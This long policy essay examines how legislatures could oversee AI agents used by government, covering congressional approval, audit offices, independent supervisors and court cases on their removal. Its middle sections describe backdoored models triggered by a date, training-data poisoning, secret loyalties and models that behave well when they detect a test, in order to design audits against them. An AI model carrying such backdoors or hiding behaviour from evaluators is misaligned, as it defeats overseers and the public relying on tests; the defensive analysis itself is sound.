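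Members also need less technical knowledge than the objection assumes. They oversee hospitals without being able to perform surgery. A member can ask the housing minister how many payments the department had to restore, who warned the minister about the rule on landlords, and who can switch the agent off at a weekend. The member can judge the answers without knowing how a language model works, but needs someone who can tell her when an answer is false. That could be a commission, a national auditor or the parliament's own specialists.

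Ireland has gone furthest among the parliaments in the IPU summary. Most of its committees follow one department, but its Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence oversees how all departments adopt and use the technology. The committee has an initial mandate of two and a half years and draws on an advisory council of academics. Its first interim report, in December 2025, called for stronger regulators. The early Irish conclusion is that a permanent committee may be best in the long run. A committee of this kind suits agents that act across several departments, such as the housing agent that dealt with the debt office. However, the summary comes from the parliaments themselves and mentions no case in which the committee got a system changed or stopped.

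South Africa's parliament has begun training all its members in the basics of AI, and the country's experience suggests that scrutiny does not always require specialists. The government published a draft national AI policy in early 2026 and withdrew it after public comments, some of which pointed out that AI had written parts of the text.

Members short of time may turn to AI themselves, which can help them sort documents but can also use up the time it saves. According to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, the parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said an AI tool gave an MEP wrong legal advice and legal experts then needed two days to demonstrate the error.

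Written questions are especially exposed to misuse of AI. Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi*, citing the news service Rapporteur, reports unnamed sources as saying that MEPs are sending the Commission more questions and that some use AI to inflate their record of activity. Other unnamed sources in Parliament claim that the Commission uses AI to answer. If these second-hand claims are right, some exchanges that count as parliamentary scrutiny involve hardly any thought on either side. Omtzigt and Leijten made progress with their questions because they read the answers, noticed what was missing and asked again.

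## Legislatures that approve and inspect executive AI themselves

When parliaments question ministers about a system, as the Dutch parliament did over childcare benefits, they usually do so after it is already in use. A legislature can also decide whether the executive may use a system, and employ its own inspectors to examine those in use.

California already requires police forces to get their city or county legislature's approval for the rules on using military-style equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme situations. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests. The robots were not AI agents, but the vote led to a public argument before the city's police had used them in this way. Few people would protest about a new version of a fraud-detection model, so legislators who approve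 AI need other ways to learn what they are voting on.

### Congressional approval of executive AI

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that each of the executive branch's most dangerous uses of AI require approval from the US Congress. He models the idea on the Senate's power to confirm or reject the president's nominees for the most senior posts, including the heads of departments.

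1. The executive's own staff restrain it. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law, can face prosecution, and sometimes refuse to take part in abuses.
2. Developers could build AI systems that obey every order, and one such system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.
3. The Senate examines only the most senior appointees because it has no time for the rest, and because a single junior official can do limited harm.
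4. If a few systems do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of the person who heads it.

The argument is that legislators should examine AI systems that exercise executive functions much as they examine department heads. No American department uses AI this way yet, but one might, and legislators should have a procedure ready before then.

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", for which using AI would be illegal unless Congress specifically permitted it. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies would have no such uses, and an AI agent that pays housing benefit would probably not need a vote in Congress.

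His main example is a system that combines data the government has bought, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. The system might well find thousands of real offences, but a government could also use it against its opponents and not its allies. The opponents' lawyers would struggle to prove selective prosecution in court.

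Congress would exempt testing and development, since an agency cannot describe a system it has not been allowed to build. O'Keefe would also consider exempting "narrow" AI, on the ground that such systems are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. That exemption looks too broad. A simple model that ranks taxpayers for criminal investigation replaces hardly anyone, but an administration could use it against its opponents as easily as a more general one.

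For everything else, the president would send Congress a report on the proposed system, covering the underlying models, the safeguards and test results, who may operate the system and for what purposes, how Congress can monitor it, and which later changes are allowed. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment. The law could expire on a set date, or lapse if the agency ignored a safeguard. Members could also consider what O'Keefe calls the system's "character", meaning how it behaves where the law gives no clear answer. Nobody could define good character in a statute, but senators already make this kind of judgement about nominees.

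Members would need help approving and inspecting these systems. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, some shared non-partisan staff, and secure rooms for examining classified systems. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. Separate staffs give each party advice it trusts, but they could produce two opposed accounts of the same test. It would be better for the shared staff to run the tests and the party staffs to argue about what the results mean.

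### Copies, updates and withdrawn consent

An agency can copy an AI system into a thousand offices in an afternoon and replace the underlying model overnight, whereas a newly confirmed official is one person who will be much the same next month. Congress might therefore approve one system in January and find a very different one in use in March.

O'Keefe proposes writing the permitted changes into the approval. Congress could allow changes that maintain core functions, improve the interface or strengthen cybersecurity, but forbid the agency to adapt the software for riskier uses. It could also start with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grows.

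However, a change made for a harmless purpose can alter the system's decisions. Carvao points out in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy* that an agency that switches vendors may also change what its system detects, downplays or misses. The same could happen when a vendor replaces a model with its successor, a change that an agency could easily present as maintenance.

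Defining permitted changes by their effect on decisions would be safer. Suppose the agency keeps 10,000 old case files that the vendor has never seen, and runs every new version on them. The approved version recommends 400 people for investigation and the new one recommends 410. Although the totals are similar, only 300 people appear on both lists, so the update has dropped a quarter of the people originally recommended and added 110 others. Congress could allow small shifts under the existing approval and require a new vote for large ones. Urgent security repairs could go ahead for a month while Congress decides.

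An AI system is in one respect easier to examine than a nominee, who rehearses answers and may break promises once in office. Evaluators can give a copy of the system thousands of hypothetical orders, some of them unlawful, and count how often it complies. The count is less reliable if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

Withdrawing consent is harder than the comparison with confirmation suggests, because Congress can end an approval early only by passing another law. The president can veto that law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president could therefore keep using a prosecution system long after Congress had turned against it. With an expiry date, the president would need a majority to continue using the system. O'Keefe mentions expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but they should be standard for every protected use.

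Enforcement has a similar weakness. Employees who knowingly broke the ban, and vendors who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe's model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted. Prosecutors are not known to have brought a criminal case under that act. They also work for the Justice Department, which would be one of the main users of the protected systems. Vendors may take the threat more seriously, since the next administration could prosecute them.

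O'Keefe's strongest objection to his own proposal, in his view, is that Congress is too divided and has too little expertise to approve and inspect executive AI well. If such systems were banned by default, a deadlocked Congress would keep even a good one out of use. He replies that automating the executive without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses set army funding in detail, down to soldiers' daily rations. This precedent shows that Congress has the authority to control such details, but not that today's Congress would do so sensibly. A majority loyal to the president might approve everything, while a hostile one might block a useful system to win an unrelated dispute. The generous development budget he recommends would add pressure to approve, because members dislike rejecting something they have already funded.

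The risk of deadlock over legislative approval is acceptable for a few functions in which abuse could damage democracy, but not for most administrative work, which a commission can supervise. In countries where the government normally has a majority in parliament, approval votes would rarely fail, and most of the benefit would come from making ministers publish the proposal.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

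A legislature can also set general rules in advance for every AI system the government uses, such as a requirement to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey them. The paper uses "AI henchmen" for agents whose loyalty to their masters is not limited by these duties.

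They make this proposal mainly because lawsuits are a weak deterrent in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state. If nobody can hold an official liable for an unlawful order, it helps if the AI agent will not carry it out. The proposal also has a basis in existing law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes their point that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has always assumed that agents must obey the law themselves. Otherwise an employer could profit from an employee's wrongs.

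Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, and doubted that this would work for vaguely worded laws. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the government should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it power.

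Suppose that in 2016 the officials running Robodebt had told an AI agent designed to follow the law to claim debts by averaging incomes, and the agent had refused because the Social Security Act did not allow it. Officials would probably have replied that the practice was lawful, and no court had yet ruled otherwise. An agent that always deferred to its department's lawyers would then have sent the debt letters. But if the agent could never be overruled, a model's reading of the statute, shaped by the company that trained it, would have taken precedence over an elected government's.

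As a middle course, the agent could stop until a named official confirms in writing that the order is lawful, with a copy to the supervising body. Parliament would then learn about the dispute early and know whom to question, although the legal question would remain unsettled. For coercive or irreversible actions, the law could require a judge's decision instead.

Some harmful actions break no law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem of actions that are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A detective who reads one suspect's mortgage application threatens nobody's liberty, but a system that reads everyone's might. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. O'Keefe now accepts that obeying the law is not enough, because clever systems will find gaps in it and using a gap is legal by definition.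 This is his main reason for adding congressional approval. Rules take less effort per system and can cover thousands of ordinary uses, while approval lets legislators reject a system for a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

### What audit offices already do

Legislators who approve a system still need someone to check how the executive uses it. Many countries have a national audit office that does related work.

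The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), part of the legislative branch, examines whether agencies spend money lawfully and whether programmes work, mostly at the request of congressional committees or because a law requires it. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI, organised under governance, data, performance and monitoring. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of them had given complete information. Its science and technology team, founded in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

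The GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, with some exceptions, but enforcing that right can be difficult. In 2002 a federal court dismissed its suit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue in 2017. The GAO also cannot order an agency to switch off an AI system, and Congress probably could not give it that power. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head of the GAO, whom Congress can remove, may not exercise executive power. Inspectors who answer to Congress can therefore investigate and report, but someone else has to act on their findings.

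The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of government and parliament, and it chooses its own subjects. Irrgang (2021) explains in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* that each year it examines three things that algorithms affect: whether every ministry spent its money according to the rules, whether the ministry was properly organised, and what its policies achieved.

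The Netherlands Court of Audit needed criteria before it could audit algorithms, but the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The Court developed its own in consultation with government bodies and published them with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as who can change the software. Ethical questions are part of each area. An auditor using the criteria would check, for example, who is responsible for the algorithm and whether anyone has tested it for bias.

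The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some only supported staff, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of the decision, for instance on housing benefit, business support during the COVID-19 pandemic, or whether someone was medically fit to drive.

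The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements, including algorithms used by the police, the migration directorate and the office for identity data (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police had not checked for bias in software that predicted where incidents were likely. The audit shows that outside auditors can find serious faults without a scandal to direct them. Because the auditors selected the nine for risk, the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

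Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) examined AI across 70 government organisations. They reported 433 systems in current or past use, of which 167 were still experiments. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, appeared in the public register of algorithms, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, as there is in American agencies.

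At nine systems a year, auditing all 433 would take 48 years, and serious faults can go unnoticed in the meantime. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors from outside the Court of Audit had examined algorithms that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The algorithms were wrong 20 per cent of the time, or in roughly 8,800 cases a year. Someone had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people, and the error had been there since 2018. The system also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Judges use the resulting reports in sentencing. The swap went unnoticed because nobody had looked closely enough, not because auditing methods were inadequate, since anyone who compared the formulas with the original research could have found it.

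### Testing government models for secret loyalties

The Dutch auditors looked for mistakes and poor management. It is harder to find out whether somebody has deliberately trained a model to serve their own interests. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three forms such training can take. A model can have a general political bias. It can have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when it encounters a trigger such as a certain phrase or date. Or it can have a secret loyalty, and promote the interests of a particular person or group whenever it can.

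Backdoors are technically feasible today. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Further training did not remove this behaviour. In another study that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion parameters.

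The evidence on secret loyalties is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for someone across many situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simpler secret loyalties into publicly available models, and that auditors who can only question such a model may miss them. It also mentions a commercial model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This seems to be xAI's Grok 4, which searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner. The behaviour was visible to users and may not have been intended, so it is weak evidence of a deliberate plot.

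Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies, the standards institute NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and government research agencies, all of which belong to the executive, to lead the defence. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman object in *Conflict of Interest* that the executive has good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but none to look for loyalty to itself. It also has the means to obtain such loyalty, since it awards contracts, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company may comply without being asked, because firms in regulated industries learn to anticipate what officials want.

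The argument shows that a conflict of interest exists, but not that anyone has acted on it. The article's precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Asking a company to delete posts is also very different from having its engineers secretly retrain a model, which some of them might report. O'Keefe recounts a more recent dispute that shows both the government's leverage and its limits. The Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

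The conflict of interest is still reason enough for an outside evaluator, just as companies have outside auditors without anyone first proving fraud. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the version on the Foundation for American Innovation's own site, suggests making the evaluator part of the GAO or a new body similarly insulated from the executive. *Conflict of Interest* suggests an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The evaluator would have statutory authority to test both models built specially for government and the commercial ones that most offices use. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

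Inspectors could give a model hundreds of pairs of identical expense records, attributing one record in each pair to an ally of the president and the other to a rival, and check whether it flags the rival's more often. Such tests can reveal a crude loyalty. But if the loyalty affects one request in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one. A model that recognises the test may also behave well during it.

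Evaluators therefore need more than permission to ask questions. In an experiment that both versions of the article describe, researchers hid a goal in a model and had several teams of auditors look for it. The teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data found the goal, while the team that could only query the model did not. Companies guard weights and data closely, so evaluators would probably have to work on company premises. They would also have to confirm that the agency was running the model they had tested, and read the standing instructions the agency had added. For classified systems they would need security clearances, which depend largely on background checks by executive agencies.

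The incentive argument applies to Congress too, since an evaluator who answers to congressional leaders has little reason to look for a model that favours them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the access that lets a government check a model also lets it influence the model, and Congress would have the same access. Having several evaluators would reduce this risk. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy from several vendors and to get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system they test. Dillingham and his co-authors want independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress. These researchers would mostly lack access to the models' weights, but congressional offices use many of the same models. Companies that had grown used to outside tests would also find it harder to refuse such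 tests later.

### Automated inspectors for Congress

Human inspectors could not read everything that thousands of government AI agents do. The essay *Rapid fire governance* proposes that Congress use AI to do this reading. The essay's web page is unsigned, but the text is the sixth chapter of *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book by Jordan Ezra Fisher, a programmer with a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics. He presents the chapter as a broad collection of ideas, some of them bad, so it is fairer to treat his proposals as starting points.

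Fisher begins with the inspectors general, whom a 1978 law placed inside federal agencies to find waste and abuse. In his account, Congress had no means of hiring and managing them, so it left them within the executive, where presidents can misuse their control over them. Automated inspectors would not need such management, and their number could grow along with the number of the executive's AI agents. Both branches would vet the inspectors for impartiality. The inspectors would have minute-by-minute access to the agents' every input, output and chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers).

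Direct access to agents' records would solve the problem the Ombudsman faced with Robodebt, when departments misled the office. It would also give politicians a great deal of sensitive information, including tax returns, medical histories and the names of informants. A single copy of all these records would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. A better arrangement would keep the records inside each agency, run the inspecting software there, and send Congress only its findings and a sample of anonymised cases. Inspectors could get names after explaining why they need them, and a small group with security clearances could handle classified work.

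Members could also misuse the inspectors for partisan purposes. A majority hostile to the president could search millions of records for anything embarrassing, and a friendly majority could leave an alarming report unread. Vetting by both branches does not prevent either abuse, and it gives the executive a veto over its own inspector. Congress could publish the search instructions and give the minority a right to start inspections. Similarly, a quarter of the members of Germany's parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

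The separation of powers also limits what Congress can inspect. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), which concerned a president's personal financial records, the Supreme Court held that Congress may demand information only for a valid legislative purpose, and that courts must look carefully at how much it asks for. Congress would find it hard to justify a permanent feed of everything, especially if the feed included a president's requests for confidential advice. It could much more easily justify demanding records of what agents did to citizens.

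### Computing power equal to the executive's

Fisher also wants every member of Congress to have AI as capable as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole to have as much computing power as the executive. Equal capability makes sense for inspection, because a weaker system may not understand what a stronger one is doing, but the need for equal computing power is less obvious.

Suppose the executive's agents handle 10 million cases a month, and checking a case takes as much computing as deciding it. With 1 per cent of the executive's computing power, Congress could check 100,000 random cases. If one case in a thousand is wrong, the sample will contain about 100 errors, which is plenty to reveal an ordinary fault. But if an official has told the agents to harass 20 political opponents, the sample has only an 18 per cent chance of including even one of them. With equal computing power,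 Congress could check every case.

So the proposal is more useful against deliberate abuse of a few people than against common mistakes. Even for deliberate abuse, inspectors could do less work by checking every case that involves a candidate, journalist, judge or party donor, and sampling the rest. They would miss a victim who fitted none of these categories, but complaints could help them find such cases.

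Giving legislators more capable AI creates a worse secrecy problem than giving them more of it. If the executive's strongest model can break into computer networks, giving it to all 535 members' offices would create hundreds of new places from which it could leak. A shared research office could hold such models more safely. Members might also use their computing power to write campaign material or flood agencies with questions. The majority could allocate most of the computing power to itself, so the law would need to reserve a share for the minority.

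Congress sets its own budget, so the Constitution poses little obstacle to funding this work, but Congress may not be willing to pay for it. According to Transformer, the Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute says that Congress could fund its support agencies at any level it likes, but that members fear voters who think it already has too many staff. If Congress hesitates to spend $100 million, it seems unlikely to match the executive's computing budget.

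### Cutting off payment for computing

Fisher proposes that if Congress discovers unconstitutional conduct, it should be able to quickly suspend payments for the computing that runs the executive's AI. He fears that a month's delay could allow as much damage as years of abuse by human officials.

Congress normally controls public money by passing laws, so a president whose AI agents are misbehaving could veto a bill to suspend their funding. A committee or a single chamber could not order the suspension alone, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983. *Bowsher v. Synar* would probably prevent Congress from giving that power to its own inspector. Cutting off funding might not stop the agents if the government owns the computers they run on or has paid a vendor in advance.

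Such a cut is also hard to target. A government's AI agents may share data centres, so a cut aimed at abusive prosecutions could stop pensions as well. Funding disputes already harm bystanders in this way. During the 43-day US federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025, millions of Americans received food aid late.

Congress could get some of the same effect by funding each protected use separately and for a short period, such as 90 days. The money for an AI prosecution system would then run out unless both chambers voted to renew it, while pension payments continued. A hostile majority could use each renewal to demand concessions, which is a good reason to limit the method to a few dangerous functions.

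For emergencies, a court would be a better choice than Congress. A statute could let the legislature's inspectors take evidence of a serious breach to a judge, who would have 48 hours to decide whether to suspend the action at issue. Closed hearings could protect secret material, and neither party's leaders would control the decision. The agency would have to install the technical means to suspend actions before the system started work, and the inspectors would have to test it regularly.

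## Who appoints, funds and removes the supervisors

The president cannot fire a federal judge for suspending an AI prosecution system, because only Congress can remove her, by impeachment. Members of boards and commissions usually have weaker protection, and legislators who want to strengthen it face a dilemma.

A supervisor whom the housing minister can dismiss has a reason to overlook the minister's mistakes. If parliament responds by taking that power from the minister and giving it to no one else, the supervisor can suspend the minister's AI agent without good reason, or ignore a thousand tenants who have lost their rent money, and still stay in office. It seems that a supervisor independent enough to check the executive would answer to no one.

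Somebody outside the executive can hold the power of dismissal. Giving it to parliament helps less where the government has a majority, because a minister who wants to remove the commission's chair can ask her own party to vote for it. Requiring a two-thirds vote or a court's finding of misconduct makes the removal harder for her to arrange. Dismissal is also only one way to hold a supervisor to account. The chair can be required to answer a committee's questions and defend her suspensions in court without risking her post over an unpopular decision.

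### Six parts of independence

Even if a government cannot dismiss a commission's members, it can refuse to pay for their engineers. A statute therefore has to deal with at least six things.

| Part | What it protects against | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Loyalists in the posts from the start | Open competition, then confirmation by members of more than one party |
| Length of term | Members who want reappointment; one government replacing everyone | Long single terms that end in different years |
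| Grounds for removal | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | Only incapacity or serious misconduct, with a court deciding |
| Budget | Cuts as a punishment | Parliament sets it for several years, apart from the department's |
| Staff | Investigators who expect to return to the department | The commission hires and promotes its own |
| Access to information | Findings based on what the department chooses to reveal | Direct access to logs, and penalties for misleading the commission |

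Longer terms reduce the number of supervisors one government can appoint. On a commission of five, a government that lasts four years fills four seats if members serve five years and one term ends each year. It fills only two if members serve ten years and one term ends every two years. But longer terms also keep poor appointees in office longer, and someone who understood AI systems well in 2026 may not understand those of 2036.

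Weak safeguards on a supervisor's appointment, funding or removal can undo strong safeguards on the others. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies, is hard to remove. Both Houses of Parliament must vote for the removal, except in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment. But the term is only three years, the Prime Minister decides whether to renew it, and the Home Secretary provides whatever staff and premises she considers necessary. A Commissioner who severely criticised the Home Office could finish the term short of staff and then not be reappointed.

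### Commission v Germany

Data protection law provides the most useful legal precedent on whether an independent supervisor is compatible with democracy. A 1995 EU directive required every member state to have authorities that monitored the use of personal data "with complete independence". These authorities needed powers to access data, to intervene (for example, by banning its use) and to go to court. An AI commission would need much the same powers.

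Under German law, commissioners who answered only to their parliaments supervised public bodies, while other authorities supervised private companies. The governments of the Länder, Germany's 16 states, could influence or even replace the decisions of the authorities supervising companies. The European Commission challenged this power in the European Court of Justice and won (*Commission v Germany*, 2010).

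Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they supervised. It also appealed to democracy, in which voters delegate power to officials through parliament and the government. An authority that forbids a company to use its data interferes with that company's rights. If no minister can instruct the authority, nobody who answers to parliament is responsible for the interference.

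In reply to the first argument, the European Court of Justice said that independence normally means freedom from instructions and pressure from any source. A Land government might have a partnership with the company, want its database for tax or police work, or wish to protect an important local business. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, without proof that any government had interfered, because an authority might make the decisions it expected the government to want.

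The Court held that democracy allows public authorities to exist outside the ministerial hierarchy. It called a complete absence of parliamentary influence "inconceivable", but parliament can exert influence without the government by appointing the people who run the authority, defining their powers by law and requiring them to report. Courts can review their decisions.

*The Independence Illusion*, a critical article from the Society for Computers and Law, supports the view of the Court's Advocate General that the European Commission had to show that state oversight hindered the authorities. This complaint has some force, because the Court cited no case of abuse when it rejected a system that Germany had used for almost 30 years. However, if the authorities complied in advance, there would be no written instruction to find. The article also accuses the Court of creating the thing it called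 inconceivable. That goes too far, but the Court only listed what parliaments may do, so a legislature that wants an AI commission to answer to it has to write the duties into the statute.

The judgment supports independence even more strongly when the supervised party is the government, because a housing department certainly has an interest in what the supervisor concludes about its own AI agent, whereas a Land government only might have had an interest in a company's data.

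Two later rulings dealt with staffing and removal. In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria, partly because Federal Chancellery officials staffed the data protection authority that was supposed to supervise the Chancellery. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term more than two years early by replacing his office with a new authority. Without that ruling, a government could get around a ban on dismissal by abolishing the office.

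All three cases interpret data protection law, so they do not bind AI supervisors in general. The AI Act adopts the same standard for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts by requiring the supervisor to be a data protection authority or meet equivalent conditions. For welfare benefits, the Act's independence requirement is more general, which leaves room for arrangements like the proposed Irish AI Office, whose board a minister would appoint.

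### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2010), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, backed the European Commission in the German case and welcomed the judgment. Under the AI Act, the EDPS now also supervises the AI systems that EU institutions use, except those the Court of Justice uses when acting as a court. If the EU's border agency used a high-risk system to assess travellers, the EDPS could inspect it, demand corrections and take it out of use. It can also fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. Fines go back into the EU budget, which funds the institutions, so the power to stop a system is the more serious threat.

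Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is strong protection against removal, but the appointment process protects the Supervisor's independence less well. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, jointly choose the Supervisor from a shortlist drawn up by the European Commission, for a five-year term that can be renewed once. The Supervisor oversees all three institutions, so one who wants a second term needs their goodwill. In early 2025 a committee of the Parliament preferred a Commission official, while the Council preferred the incumbent, Wojciech Wiewiórowski. Academics objected that the official would be supervising his former employer. Wiewiórowski stayed in office while the Parliament and the Council disagreed.

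In its older role, the EDPS has acted against powerful institutions. In March 2024 it found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules and ordered changes. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also made changes, and the EDPS closed the case in 2025. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime, but within months the Parliament and the Council changed the law so that Europol could keep much of it. The EDPS sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible.

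To overrule the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the legislature had to change the law in public and under its own name, which is harder than a minister phoning a subordinate. The same would apply if legislators overruled the EDPS on an AI system. Privacy campaigners could still fairly call the change in the law a defeat for supervision.

### Dismissals in the United States

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law allowed this but required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes held that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General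 Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given the notice and lawfully dismissed them again, PYMNTS explained.

A notice period mainly helps keep Congress informed. A month's notice would have given members time to ask what the inspectors were investigating and whether the dismissals would end those investigations. Notice does little for the inspectors, who lose their jobs either way, and a court that later finds a violation cannot restore the time Congress lost.

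Trump also dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether intelligence agencies respect people's rights. Only one active member remained, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer act as a board.

Two of the three fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly restrict their removal. The trial court inferred a restriction from the board's design as a non-partisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Without that restriction, Judge Reggie Walton wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight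 board members were illegal, judge rules*).

The federal appeals court in Washington put his order on hold in July 2025 because it thought only explicit statutory language can protect such officials, Bloomberg Law reported. It heard the appeal in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer argued Congress had shown its intention when it moved the board out of the president's Executive Office and deleted a crucial clause from the statute. The outcome is unconfirmed. Congress could avoid such arguments by stating the protection explicitly, but since June 2026 even an explicit protection may not be enough.

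### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Its statute allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional.

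1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so officials use that power on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer to voters for what these officials do only if he can dismiss them.

Congress therefore cannot restrict the President's power to remove officials who exercise executive power. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to restrict the removal of FTC commissioners.

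Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted chaos over which other officials would lose their protection. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a dismissed National Labor Relations Board member's case, leaving in place a ruling that the president may remove board members at will, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*.

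The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Federal Reserve governors kept their protection against removal without cause because the central bank follows the tradition of two early national banks. An AI commission would have no comparable predecessor.

The ruling's majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to sue. Congress could therefore probably protect the members of a body that read AI agents' logs, tested the agents and published its findings, provided that the body worked for Congress and gave no orders.

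Congress probably could not protect the members of a commission with suspension power from dismissal by the president. The commission's lawyers could point out that the U.S. Supreme Court wrote of agencies that carry out a mandate "against private parties", whereas this commission would give orders only to the government. But stopping a department's agent means overriding the president's control of that department, which the ruling is meant to protect. American legislators could therefore let the commission suspend agents and accept that the president can dismiss its members, or protect the members and give up the suspension power. They could also pair a protected commission with a court that decides on suspensions.

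The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use Senate confirmation, a quorum and supermajority votes for commissions inside the executive. If a commission is divided three to two between the parties, a rule requiring four votes means the majority needs at least one minority vote. But a president who dislikes supervision could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, and a commission without a quorum can't suspend anything.

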